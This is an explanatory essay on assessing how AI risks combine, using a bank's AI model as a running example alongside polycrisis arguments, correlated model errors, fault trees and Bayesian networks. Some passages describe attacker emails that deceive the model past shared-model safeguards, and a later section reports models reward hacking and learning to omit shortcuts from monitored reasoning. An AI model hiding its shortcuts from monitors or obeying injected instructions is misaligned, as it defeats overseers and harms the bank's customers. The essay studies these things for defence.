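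The third case is a harm that appears only when two features that are harmless separately are combined. An assistant poses no risk of a fraudulent payment if it reads strangers' emails but cannot make payments, or if it can make payments but takes instructions only from staff. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and can make payments has an expected loss of €20,000 a year from this risk. The two features interact by the epidemiologists' definition, because the loss from combining them differs from the sum of their separate losses, which is zero. But the features are hazards that together create one risk, so this is not an interaction between two risks.

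Simpson and colleagues similarly distinguish interactions among the drivers of a single risk from interactions between several risks. An assessor has to look for both kinds. Someone who assesses the features one at a time would approve each one and leave the fraudulent payment off the list.

### The argument for an AI polycrisis

A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that make each other worse. Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that interacting harms from AI could together cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

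Bales starts from a world that resembles the present one, in which power remains divided among many people and institutions, change is slow enough for people to keep up with, and no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. Bales does not defend these assumptions, which apply only to the starting point. They set aside the best-known scenario, in which one extremely capable system takes over the world. The argument has three premises.

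AI will cause several distinct harms. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages and unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power, though not all of these need occur. How we count harms is partly a matter of convenience. We could count Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as separate harms, for example, but that wouldn't be useful.

**INTERACTION.** Together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would cause alone. Bales mentions some direct links, such as a cyberattack that spreads knowledge about weapons, but relies mainly on a more general mechanism, the loss of society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Frequent harms can exhaust institutions, as Covid at times exhausted British hospitals. Wealthy people may shield themselves from the damage and see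 little reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. This is mostly accumulation, as in the example of the bank's complaints team, but at the scale of whole societies.

The combined harm will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Power might become permanently concentrated in very few people's hands. People might also hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody steers society any more. Or AI systems might take over a weakened society when a healthy one would have stopped them.

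Bales aims to show that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve further study, but does not claim that it is inevitable or even more likely than not. Bales focuses on cases where things go badly, and acknowledges that interactions can also reduce harm. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

HARMS is the easiest premise to accept, and it is easier to accept now than in February 2025, when Bales finished the paper and language models' cyber skills were still rudimentary. It is plausible that interaction makes things worse, but Bales gives no estimate to support the "much worse" in INTERACTION. CATASTROPHE is speculative, as Bales says. Three plausible premises can add up to an unlikely conclusion. For example, if each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight.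 For a catastrophe on this scale, that would be more than enough to justify further study, so the argument achieves its modest aim, though it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

### Separating causes and counting barriers

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask for more evidence at each step. They call their approach a failure-mode analysis, but it assigns no scores, unlike the engineering method with a similar name. It also does not estimate the probability of extinction. For each pathway to catastrophe, they examine what starts the harm, how it spreads, which barriers should stop it and why those barriers would fail. Evidence for one of these steps does not establish the others.

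When several failures occur together, Sienicki and Sienicki want assessors to find out whether one led to another (propagation) or whether all had the same cause. Correlation alone does not show a cascade. This matters for the polycrisis argument because the spread of AI is a common cause of all the harms Bales considers. Unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks could rise together for that reason alone. If the harms did not affect each other, the expected total loss would be the sum of the expected losses from each, however closely the harms coincided, and INTERACTION would be false.

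Bales describes ways in which one harm would worsen another. Researchers would therefore have to test these mechanisms, for example by checking whether places with more disinformation respond more slowly to other emergencies of similar size. A graph in which all the harms rise together would not help, because they could do so by coincidence.

Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that permanence needs a separate argument. A society may suffer enormous damage and still recover, and failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. This is a fair challenge to CATASTROPHE, which requires the concentration of power or the loss of control to last. They do not claim that a combination of smaller failures is more likely to lead to disaster than a single large failure.

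Their advice on barriers is also useful for systems much smaller than a civilisation. Safeguards that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure or information, so their number matters less than what they depend on. The bank lists three safeguards against a fraudulent payment: the filter, the monitoring program and the clerk. Suppose the filter and the monitoring program run on the same model as the assistant, and the clerk sees only the assistant's summary of each email. An email that deceives the model may then get past both programs, and the assistant's summary may give the clerk no reason to object. The bank would then have no working safeguard against that email. Showing the clerk the original email and the recipient's account details would give the bank a safeguard that does not depend on the model.

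## Why separate ratings do not add up to a joint rating

In the bank's table, the chance of a fraudulent payment in a given year is 10%, and the chance of a monitoring failure is also 10%. The bank loses most when both happen together, but it cannot calculate how likely that is from these two figures.

### What two probabilities leave open

Suppose that whenever a fraudulent payment and a monitoring failure happen in the same year, they overlap, and the attacker gets ten extra transfers through before anyone notices, rather than the two in the earlier example. The overlap adds €2 million to the separate losses of €200,000 and €20,000, so the bank loses €2.22 million.

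For any two events with probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that both occur has an upper and a lower limit:

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ joint probability ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

The upper limit holds because two events cannot coincide more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit is above zero only if the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. If one event happens in 70 years out of 100 and another in 60, both must happen in at least 30 of the 100 years. The probabilities of the bank's two failures add up to only 20%, so the failures might never coincide, and their joint probability can be anything from 0% to 10%.

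If the failures are independent, the probability that both occur is 10% × 10% = 1%. They never coincide if the assistant stops making payments whenever monitoring is down, and they always coincide if every email that obtains a payment also disables the monitoring and nothing else disables it.

| Relation between the failures | Joint probability | Expected loss of the pair per year | Colour of the joint event |
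| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They never coincide | 0% | €22,000 | Green |
| They are independent | 1% | €42,000 | Amber |
| They always coincide | 10% | €222,000 | Red |

The expected loss is the sum of the separate estimates (€22,000) plus the joint probability times €2 million. The colours come from the bank's first matrix, in which a loss of this size is green below a probability of 1%, amber from 1% and red from 5%. In the version the bank adapted for sifting, it is amber at any probability below 5%. An assessor who knows only that each failure has a probability of 10% cannot rule out any of the three rows.

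Between independence and complete overlap, the joint probability depends on the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent events and, when *p* and *q* are equal, 1 for events that always coincide:

joint probability = *pq* + ρ × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

For the bank, the joint probability is 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.25, which many people would call weak, raises the joint probability to 3.25% and the expected loss to €87,000, about twice what it would be if the failures were independent.

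Correlations of this size occur between AI models' errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on five datasets and measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. The errors in the models' text answers had an average correlation of 0.25, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes". This matters to the bank if it relies on one AI model to catch another's mistakes.

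Using models from different families helped little at best. In one version of the test, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly. This can happen because the joint probability also depends on how often each model fails. If the bank switched to a monitoring program that failed in 15% of years instead of 10%, the joint probability would rise from 4.2% to 4.3%, even if the program's correlation with the payment risk fell from 0.36 to 0.26.

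### Many more combinations than risks

The bank's four risks form six pairs, four groups of three and one group of all four, which makes 11 combinations. In general, *n* risks form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2^*n* − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more. Each risk either happens or doesn't, which gives 2^*n* possibilities, and the second formula subtracts the *n* cases where only one risk happens and the one case where none does.

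| Risks | Pairs | Combinations of two or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

An assessor who spends half an hour on each combination could review the 45 pairs among ten risks in about three working days, but would need about three months to review all 1,013 combinations of two or more risks.

The probabilities of every pair of events don't determine the probability of a larger combination. Suppose the clerk's check also fails in 10% of years, and the bank knows that each pair among the payment, the monitoring failure and the clerk's failure occurs together in 1% of years. If the three were independent, all of them would occur together in 0.1% of years. But the same pair probabilities allow anything from 0% to 1%, and at 1% any two occur only when the third does too.

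*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that the gap can be large in practice. On a set of mathematics problems, every AI model in the comparison failed on the same 5.2%, about 2.5 times the share that a statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of AI models.

### What colours and class numbers leave out

To find the expected loss from a pair of risks, an assessor needs the probability of each, the dependence between them and the extra loss if both occur. Ratings don't contain enough of this information. In the bank's matrix, the payment and the monitoring failure are both in likelihood class 3, which runs from 5% to just under 25%. Even if the assessor assumes that they are independent, their joint probability could be anywhere from 0.25% to about 6%. With a loss of €2.22 million, the joint risk could therefore be rated green, amber or red.

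The severity classes are no more help. They describe what each failure costs when it happens alone, so neither includes the extra €2 million.

All four of the bank's risks are amber in the matrix, so any rule that combines only their colours, such as taking the higher of the two, must give all six pairs the same joint colour. But a fraudulent payment during a monitoring failure costs the bank €2 million extra, while wrong advice during one may cost it nothing extra. Rating every pair amber can understate the risk of the fraudulent payment pair, and rating every pair red overstates the risk of the wrong advice pair.

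*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that a rating can hide a difference of orders of magnitude. Joint events make this more likely because their losses can be far larger than those from either event alone.

### Why joint failures leave few records

The bank would struggle to estimate the joint probability from experience. If each failure happens about once in ten years and they are independent, both happen in the same year only about once a century. If the bank has ten years of records with no year in which both happened, the 95% upper bound on the yearly joint probability is about 26%, by the same reasoning as for the 300 test emails. That bound doesn't help, because the bank already knew that the joint probability could not be above the 10% probability of each failure alone.

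The same shortage affects testing. Only three of the bank's 300 test emails led to a payment order, so only those three can show whether the monitoring program would catch a fraudulent payment. Even if it caught all three, it could still miss up to 63% of such payments.

If thirty similar banks pooled ten years of records each, and none had seen a coincidence in those 300 years of operation, the upper bound would fall to 1%. But this calculation assumes the banks' records are independent. If all thirty use assistants built on the same model, one faulty update could hit them all in the same week.

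*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance mathematics to software subscriptions, describes this problem for companies that sell AI services. A decline in a model's quality can raise costs for all of a company's customers at once, so the company can't treat their costs as independent. Insurers have established methods for such risks, but there are too few records of AI catastrophes to estimate how likely extreme losses are to occur together. The paper suggests using records of cloud outages and similar incidents instead, which is probably better than guessing. However, cloud outages are mostly accidents, while a fraudster may deliberately look for an email that defeats two safeguards at once.

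Records can also leave out joint failures that did happen. When one AI model checks another and both make the same mistake, the check does not flag it. In another part of their study, Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Disagreement between two such classifiers exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate one's errors. An organisation that learns about errors only when its checkers disagree would therefore underestimate how often they fail together.

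### Choosing safeguards one at a time

Organisations that rate risks separately often rank them too, then fund safeguards from the top of the list down until the money runs out. In *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (2009), Cox argues that this method wastes part of the budget when the safeguards' benefits are uncertain and correlated.

Suppose the bank can afford two of three safeguards that cost the same. A filter and a monitoring program use the same detection model, which has an 80% chance of working. Each saves €100,000 if the model works and nothing if it doesn't. The third safeguard is a clerk, who has a 75% chance of saving €100,000 whether or not the model works. On average, the filter and the monitoring program save €80,000 each and the clerk saves €75,000, so a bank that ranks the safeguards by average savings will buy the filter and the monitoring program.

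| Safeguards | Average saving | Chance of saving nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter and monitoring program | €160,000 | 20% |
| Filter and clerk | €155,000 | 5% |

If the bank needs to save at least €100,000 to avoid serious trouble, it should buy the filter and the clerk. It gives up €5,000 on average, but cuts the chance of saving nothing from one in five to one in twenty. Scoring each safeguard separately cannot lead to this choice, because the clerk is worth more alongside a program than the second program is.

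Cox's argument assumes that the bank wants to maximise its expected utility, so it can give large losses disproportionate weight. A bank that cares only about the average outcome, and whose savings add up, loses nothing by ranking in this example.

But safeguards often prevent the same harm, and ranking them by their separate effects can then also reduce the average amount of harm prevented. Suppose two filters each stop the same 60% of attacks, and a clerk stops half of the attacks the filters catch and half of those they miss. If we can use only two of these safeguards, ranking them by how many attacks each stops would lead us to choose both filters, which together stop only 60%, while one filter and the clerk would stop 80%.

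Cox recommends choosing the best set of safeguards instead, as investors choose a portfolio, and notes that scoring systems for terrorism, software vulnerabilities and business risks generally don't do this. A computer can easily compare all 120 ways to choose three safeguards from ten. Estimating how far the safeguards' benefits overlap is harder, because it requires joint data that organisations usually lack.

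### The independence assumption in AI risk models

Risk models that estimate harm step by step have the same problem with their inputs. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". An AI model's capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection.

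Suppose an attack has five steps, and for each step there is a 50% chance that a new AI model can carry it out. If the steps are independent, there is about a 3% chance that the model can carry out the whole attack. If one underlying skill decides all five, the chance is 50%.

Assuming independence can instead overstate the risk when there are alternative routes to the same harm. If three routes are independent and each has a 30% chance of being open, the attacker has a 66% chance of finding at least one open. If the same skill opens all three, the chance is only 30%. Assuming independence can therefore make an estimate either too high or too low.

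Experiments with AI models also give little support for the assumption of independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models are more strongly correlated. Better models may therefore fail less often but fit the assumption less well. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges on a panel were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was worth only about two independent judges. These were errors on test items rather than real harms, but a company that uses several AI models in a row as safeguards also relies on their errors being independent.

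Multiplying probabilities gives the exact answer if each one is the probability that a step succeeds *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*. The six-step method of Murray and colleagues uses expert estimates of these probabilities and can also represent a common cause, such as an attacker's skill. However, it treats alternative routes as independent unless they share steps. It also leaves out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although more criminals would probably try an attack that works more often.

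This link would affect the bank's estimate of 42 attempts a year with a 1% success rate, which gives an average of 0.42 payment orders a year. Suppose the filter is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong filter lets through 0.5% of attacks and attracts only 20 attempts a year, while a weak one lets through 1.5% and attracts 64. The averages are still 42 attempts and 1%, but the expected number of payment orders rises to 0.53 a year.

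The difference can change the bank's priorities. A second weakness that always attracts 48 attempts a year, with a success rate of 1%, leads to 0.48 payment orders a year. Multiplying averages makes it look worse than the first weakness, but it is less serious if the losses per order are the same.

In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue against a formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. They point out that correlations between the three terms can reverse a ranking, and that one small counterexample disproves a general claim that the formula sets priorities correctly. This is logically correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice.

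The best defence of assuming independence is that modelling the correlations may be no better. A risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairwise correlations, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these extra inputs can defeat the purpose of including them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* lists dependence between steps among the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk. This is a good reason to keep risk models small, but it doesn't justify reporting only the result for independence, since the bank can calculate the two extremes of dependence in a minute and see whether the assumption matters.

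### When a simpler calculation is enough

The bank may not always need the joint probability. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses can be added whether or not the risks are independent, provided that each estimate describes the loss in the real, interacting system and nobody counts the same loss twice. For example, if the payment and the monitoring failure are independent and the bank includes the extra €2 million loss in the payment risk, that risk's expected loss becomes €40,000. Adding €2,000 for the monitoring failure gives the correct total of €42,000. If both estimates included the extra loss, the total would be too high, at €62,000.

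This can save a lot of work where records are good. If a bank has a long history of fraud losses, its figures already reflect the interaction, because some of those frauds happened while monitoring was down. But the €20,000 estimate for the payment assumes that monitoring works. A corrected estimate would exceed the bank's limit of €25,000 if the two failures coincided in more than 0.25% of years, a quarter of the rate for independent failures. The bank therefore has to account for the dependence when it makes the separate estimates, rather than when it adds them.

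A correct sum of expected losses also leaves out the chance of an extreme loss. Consider two other risks that each have a 10% chance of costing €1 million, with no extra loss if they coincide:

| | Never coincide | Independent | Always coincide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss per year | €200,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Chance of losing exactly €1 million | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| Chance of losing €2 million | 0% | 1% | 10% |

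Suppose a bank can survive a loss of at most €1.5 million. These two risks cannot make it fail in the first case, but in the last case it has a 10% chance of failing each year.

One could also reasonably object that most pairs of risks hardly matter. The upper limit on the joint probability helps to identify these pairs, because an interaction can add at most min(*p*, *q*) times the extra loss to the expected loss. If wrong advice during a monitoring failure costs at most €5,000 more than the two would separately, the interaction adds at most 10% × €5,000 = €500 a year, so the bank can drop this pair without estimating how dependent the two risks are.

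Even the interaction between the payment and the monitoring failure might be minor. If monitoring outages last three days and are independent of attacks, outages and attacks would rarely overlap even when both happen in the same year, and the interaction would add only about €160 a year. That estimate would be far too low if attackers could detect or cause an outage.

Some evidence suggests that joint failure can be negligible. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports a second test, in which 52 AI models answered 130 graduate-level science questions and never all got the same question wrong. The 95% upper bound on the rate of joint failure was 3%, below the 5.2% on the mathematics problems. An organisation therefore can't infer from rare joint failures in one case that they will be rare in its own.

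Dropping minor pairs can also hide a serious combination of three failures. Suppose the filter, the monitoring program and the clerk can each stop a fraudulent payment on their own. If any two fail, the third still stops the payment, so all three pairs look negligible, but the bank loses €2 million if all three fail. Small interactions can also add up, since 45 pairs at €500 each come to €22,500 a year.

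The bank could instead set every joint probability to its upper limit. For a single pair this is simple and cautious, and it makes sense if the bank can remove the interaction cheaply, for example by having the assistant stop making payments whenever monitoring is down. But it raises the estimate for the pair to €222,000, more than five times the figure for independent failures. Doing this for every combination of ten risks could produce so many red ratings that they would no longer help the bank set priorities.

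The worst case also depends on what the bank is trying to avoid. If it fears a loss of €2.22 million, the worst case is that the two failures always coincide. If its emergency team can handle only one bad year in ten, the worst case is that the failures never coincide, because the team then has to respond in 20% of years instead of 10%. Even for the large loss, the upper limit covers only the probability. The extra €2 million is still an estimate, and if the attacker could make twenty extra transfers instead of ten, the bank's "worst case" would be far too low.

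## Methods for assessing risks together

To narrow down a joint probability, the bank's assessors have to find out which risks affect each other and by how much. Most techniques for this come from engineering. Some need only a few hours of discussion, while others need numbers the bank may not have.

### Tables of pairs

The simplest technique is a table that lists the same risks down the side and across the top. In each cell, assessors write how the risk in the row would change the risk in the column.

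| If this happens | Fraudulent payment | Leak | Wrong advice | Monitoring failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent payment | – | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Leak | More likely | – | No effect | No effect |
| Wrong advice | More severe | No effect | – | No effect |
| Monitoring failure | More severe | More severe | No effect | – |

Criminals can use leaked details to write convincing emails, and complaints about advice delay reports of fraud. Without monitoring, both a theft and a leak go on for longer. The table has 12 cells, two for each pair of risks, because either risk can affect the other. With 20 risks, it would have 380 cells. Three of the four effects fall on the fraudulent payment, so the assessors should examine that risk first.

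Cross-impact analysis uses probabilities instead of words to describe how one risk affects another. It is one of the techniques in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other safety-critical industries. Suppose leaks happen in 2% of years and fraudulent payments in 10%, and the assessors estimate that a leak would raise the chance of a fraudulent payment in the same year to 40%. Both would then happen in 0.8% of years, and a payment without a leak in 9.2%. A leak would also occur in 8% of the years with a payment.

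With figures, unlike words, the assessors can check whether their estimates are consistent. If a colleague had estimated that 30% of the years with a fraudulent payment also have a leak, both would have to happen in 3% of all years. Leaks happen in only 2%, so one of the estimates must be wrong. The assessors should also distinguish evidence from causes, because news of a fraudulent payment should raise their estimate for a leak from 2% to 8% even though payments do not cause leaks.

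A table of paired failures cannot show a combination of three. It also leaves out common causes, such as a faulty model update, unless somebody adds a row for them.

Wisakanto and colleagues use pairs earlier, before there is a list of risks. Their main technique varies one aspect of an AI system at a time, so it can miss a harm that arises only if two aspects change. They therefore add a step, aspect interaction analysis, to examine how risks from one aspect might amplify risks from another.

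Suppose the bank plans to give its assistant a longer memory and permission to add new payees. With only the longer memory, an attacker could plant an account number but not get money sent to it. With only the new permission, the attacker would have to put the account number and the payment order in one email, which the filter is good at detecting. With both, the attacker can send the account number in March and ask for a payment to "the usual supplier" in April, and neither email looks like an attack.

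The number of pairs makes this step difficult, since 50 aspects form 1,225 pairs. The framework also reports the highest risk level it finds, so an interaction affects the result only if the assessors write it up as a separate scenario. The step is good for finding interactions, but someone still has to estimate how likely and severe each one is.

### Fault trees and shared causes

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards through the failures that could produce it, using AND gates where all the failures have to happen and OR gates where any one is enough. Jackson and colleagues trace the large-scale use of this method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study combined fault trees with event trees, which run forwards from a first failure to its possible consequences.

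A fraudulent payment leaves the bank only if there is a harmful email, the filter misses it, and the payment check also fails. Engineers look for the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the outcome, called minimal cut sets. A short set is a warning that only a few failures are needed. If the filter and the payment check run on the same model, deceiving that model may be enough to defeat both.

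If two checks each miss 1% of harmful emails and fail independently, 1% × 1% = 0.01% of harmful emails, or one in 10,000, get past both.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures have a cause that defeats both, such as a phrase that deceives the model. The shared cause then lets 0.1% of harmful emails past both checks. Each check also misses another 0.9% for reasons of its own, so

chance that both fail = 0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.11%

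That is about one email in 925, or 11 times as many as with independent checks. Engineers call the shared fraction the *beta factor*. The table gives the result for other fractions, and for a third check with the same weakness:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two checks fail | Three checks fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
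| 25% | 0.26% | 0.25% |

A third check makes the system 100 times safer if the failures are independent, but makes almost no difference if a tenth of them have a common cause. The bank would do better to keep two checks and reduce the share of failures with a common cause from 10% to 1%, for instance by replacing one check with a fixed list of approved payees.

When checks fail this rarely, the shared fraction is almost the same as the correlation between their failures. The last row therefore corresponds to the average correlation of 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues found between the errors of AI models. They tested models on false claims rather than fraudulent emails, so the bank can't simply adopt their figure, but a shared fraction of 10% is not a pessimistic assumption.

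The calculation can understate the risk from attackers because it treats harmful emails as if they arrived at random. A criminal who finds a phrase that deceives the model will use it again, so the shared cause may be present in only 0.1% of possible emails but in most of the emails that criminals send.

Fault trees assume that engineers can list the ways a system fails. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that mask the error. Wisakanto and colleagues add that engineers can divide a power grid, but not a neural network, into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system may find a path to failure that is not in the tree. These objections apply most strongly to the model's internals. The bank can still treat the model as a single part that sometimes fails and draw the tree for the filter, the checks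 and the people around it.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents each event as a node and each direct influence as an arrow. Each node has a table that lists the event's probability for each combination of its causes. Analysts can also use the network to work backwards from an observed failure to its likely cause, which they can't do with a simple fault tree.

Suppose one update in twenty leaves the bank's model faulty. The filter and the payment check each miss 1% of harmful emails when the model is sound and 50% when it is faulty. Given the model's state, the two checks fail independently. The network has three nodes, with an arrow from "model faulty" to each check.

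Over all updates, each check misses 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45% of harmful emails. Both checks miss 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 25% ≈ 1.26%. Someone who knew only the 3.45% and squared it would get 0.12%, about ten times too low.

Then a member of staff discovers that a harmful email has got past the filter. A faulty model makes such a miss much more likely, so the probability that the model is faulty rises from 5% to 72%. The chance that the payment check will miss the same email rises from 3.45% to about 37%. On these numbers, the bank should stop automatic payments after a single miss, before anyone tests the payment check.

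If staff had switched the filter off for maintenance, the email would again get through, but this would be no evidence about the model, and the payment check would still miss only 3.45%. A correlation alone cannot distinguish the two situations. Jackson and colleagues describe the mathematics that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions such as switching off the filter.

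The main limit is the number of probabilities a network needs. A node with *k* yes-or-no causes needs 2^*k* probabilities, so three causes need 8 and ten need 1,024, more than any expert could estimate carefully. Jackson and colleagues list both the number of probabilities and the computing effort among the obstacles to large networks.

A common shortcut, the "noisy-OR" rule, assumes that each cause can produce the effect independently of the others, so ten causes need only ten probabilities. But the rule leaves out any extra effect that two causes have together, which is what the bank wants to find. Assessors can reasonably use the shortcut for most causes and a full table for the few they suspect of reinforcing each other.

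A Bayesian network also cannot contain a loop. If complaints slow down the fraud team, and undetected fraud causes more complaints, the arrows lead back to where they started. Modellers can get around this by copying every node for each week, so that this week's complaints affect next week's fraud. Modelling four risks over a year then takes 208 nodes, and somebody has to estimate how strongly one week's risks affect the next week's.

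### Accidents in which every part works

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* also includes *system-theoretic process analysis*, a technique for finding accidents that can happen even when no part fails. The assessors first agree on the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information each controller receives.

For every control action, analysts consider four ways it could lead to a loss: the controller does not take the action when it should, takes it when it should not, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or continues too long. Finally, they work out why a controller might make each of these errors.

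At the bank, the clerk and the monitoring program both control payments, the clerk by approving them and the program by blocking suspicious ones. Suppose the clerk approves any payment the program has not blocked, and the program skips any the clerk has approved. If the clerk approves a payment before the program gets to it, neither has examined it. Both have followed their rules, so a fault tree that lists only broken parts would not contain this accident.

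The analysis leads directly to a requirement, such as that the program must examine every payment before the money leaves, even if a clerk has approved it. But it gives no probability, so the bank can't compare the result with its €25,000 limit or decide which of two such problems is worse. It also depends on the diagram. If the assessors forget to show that the clerk sees only the assistant's summary of an email, they will not ask what happens when the summary is wrong.

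### Simulating the whole system

A simulation can include the loops that a Bayesian network leaves out. The assessors write rules for how each part of the system behaves, choose a starting state, and use a computer to calculate what happens week by week.

Suppose the complaints team receives 48 new cases a week and can handle 50. In addition, for every ten cases in the backlog, one customer a week complains a second time. Next week's backlog is then

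next backlog = 1.1 × current backlog − 2

A backlog of 20 stays at 20. If a faulty update produces a backlog of 15, the team clears it in about 15 weeks. If it produces a backlog of 30, repeat complaints come in faster than the team can clear them, and the backlog reaches about 140 after half a year. The second update did only twice as much damage as the first, but the team never recovers from it without help. A table of pairs would not show this difference, because it would list both cases as "more severe".

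The tipping point depends on a guess about the share of waiting customers who complain again each week. If only three in a hundred do, the tipping point rises from 20 to about 67 cases, and the team recovers from both updates. The assessors should therefore run the simulation with a range of values for this share, which would show them here that counting repeat complaints for a month is worthwhile.

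A simulation can also run actual AI agents with invented customers and attackers. Darius and colleagues point out that good behaviour by each part does not guarantee good behaviour by the whole, so researchers have to judge the effects on the whole system. In one of their scenarios, trading agents in an electricity market follow each other and make prices unstable, a problem that might be missed if each agent were scored only on its own trades.

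### A safeguard that weakened another

The techniques described so far help assessors organise what they already suspect. An analysis by Google measures an interaction between two safeguards during the training of an AI model.

Developers train models partly by rewarding good results. A model can learn to earn the reward through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can penalise shortcuts, and they can also monitor the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which often shows what it is about to do. If the penalty also applies to the written reasoning, the model may learn to leave its shortcuts out of it, which would make monitoring less effective.

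*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety for its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of an existing training run. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

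If the 26% also holds for the shortcuts themselves, 100 shortcuts at the start correspond to 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The number of shortcuts that a reader of the reasoning would miss roughly quadrupled. The terms fell by 61%, but the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, perhaps because it now mentioned them more briefly. Someone who tracked only the terms would have wrongly reported a great success.

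Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about the 26%, because models may find more shortcuts as training goes on, with or without such a penalty. The run was also small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

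Training can also accidentally put pressure on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second independent incident of this kind at the company. The 8% figure measures how often the mistake happened, not how much it changed the model. But a training mistake like this can both make a model behave worse and hide the evidence, and rating those two risks separately leaves out their common cause.

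Duddu and colleagues explain the side effects of defences by how closely a model fits its training data. This explanation would probably not have predicted Google's result, because the penalty acted directly on what the model wrote. A developer who adds a safeguard therefore has to measure its effect on the other safeguards.

### Testing two safeguards together

The bank can measure whether its own safeguards interact by testing four versions of its system: with neither safeguard, with the filter only, with the later payment checks only, and with both. It sends the same 10,000 harmful emails to each version and counts the fraudulent payments that go through. Suppose the results are as follows:

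| | No payment checks | With payment checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No filter** | 1,000 | 250 |
| **With filter** | 100 | 60 |

The filter alone stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the payment checks alone stop 75%. If the two worked independently, the checks would stop 75 of the 100 attacks that get past the filter, leaving 25. Instead, 60 remain, because the emails that get past the filter also tend to produce payments that look normal.

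This would change the bank's risk model, which assumed that a quarter of the payment orders pass the later checks. That figure came from the fraud department's past record, which covered payments that the filter had never examined. With the measured rate, each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success instead of 0.25%. At 42 attempts a year, the yearly probability of a loss rises from 10% to about 22%, and the expected loss rises to about €45,000, well above the bank's limit.

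The test has to be large. With 1,000 emails per version, the same rates would produce 6 payments, compared with the 2.5 expected under independence, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Chance becomes a very unlikely explanation with 10,000 emails per version. A bank that can run only a small test should first collect emails that get past the filter and then try those against the payment checks, since the other emails provide no information about this interaction.

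Measurement is harder for systems of many agents because the number of versions to test doubles with each part that can be switched on or off, so ten parts would need 1,024 versions. Darius and colleagues note that many experiments demonstrate single risks of interacting agents, but their overview is based on scenarios and existing literature. Testers can use it to choose which combinations to test first, but not to estimate how often those combinations fail.

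### Turning several ratings into one

People usually want a single rating for the whole system, even after assessors have studied how its risks interact. Published schemes for assessing AI produce this rating in different ways. Germany's Data Ethics Commission and the Alan Turing Institute take the highest rating on any dimension. The VCIO scoring scheme takes an average. Other schemes add points for possible harms and subtract points for safeguards, or use a weighted sum in which some dimensions count for more.

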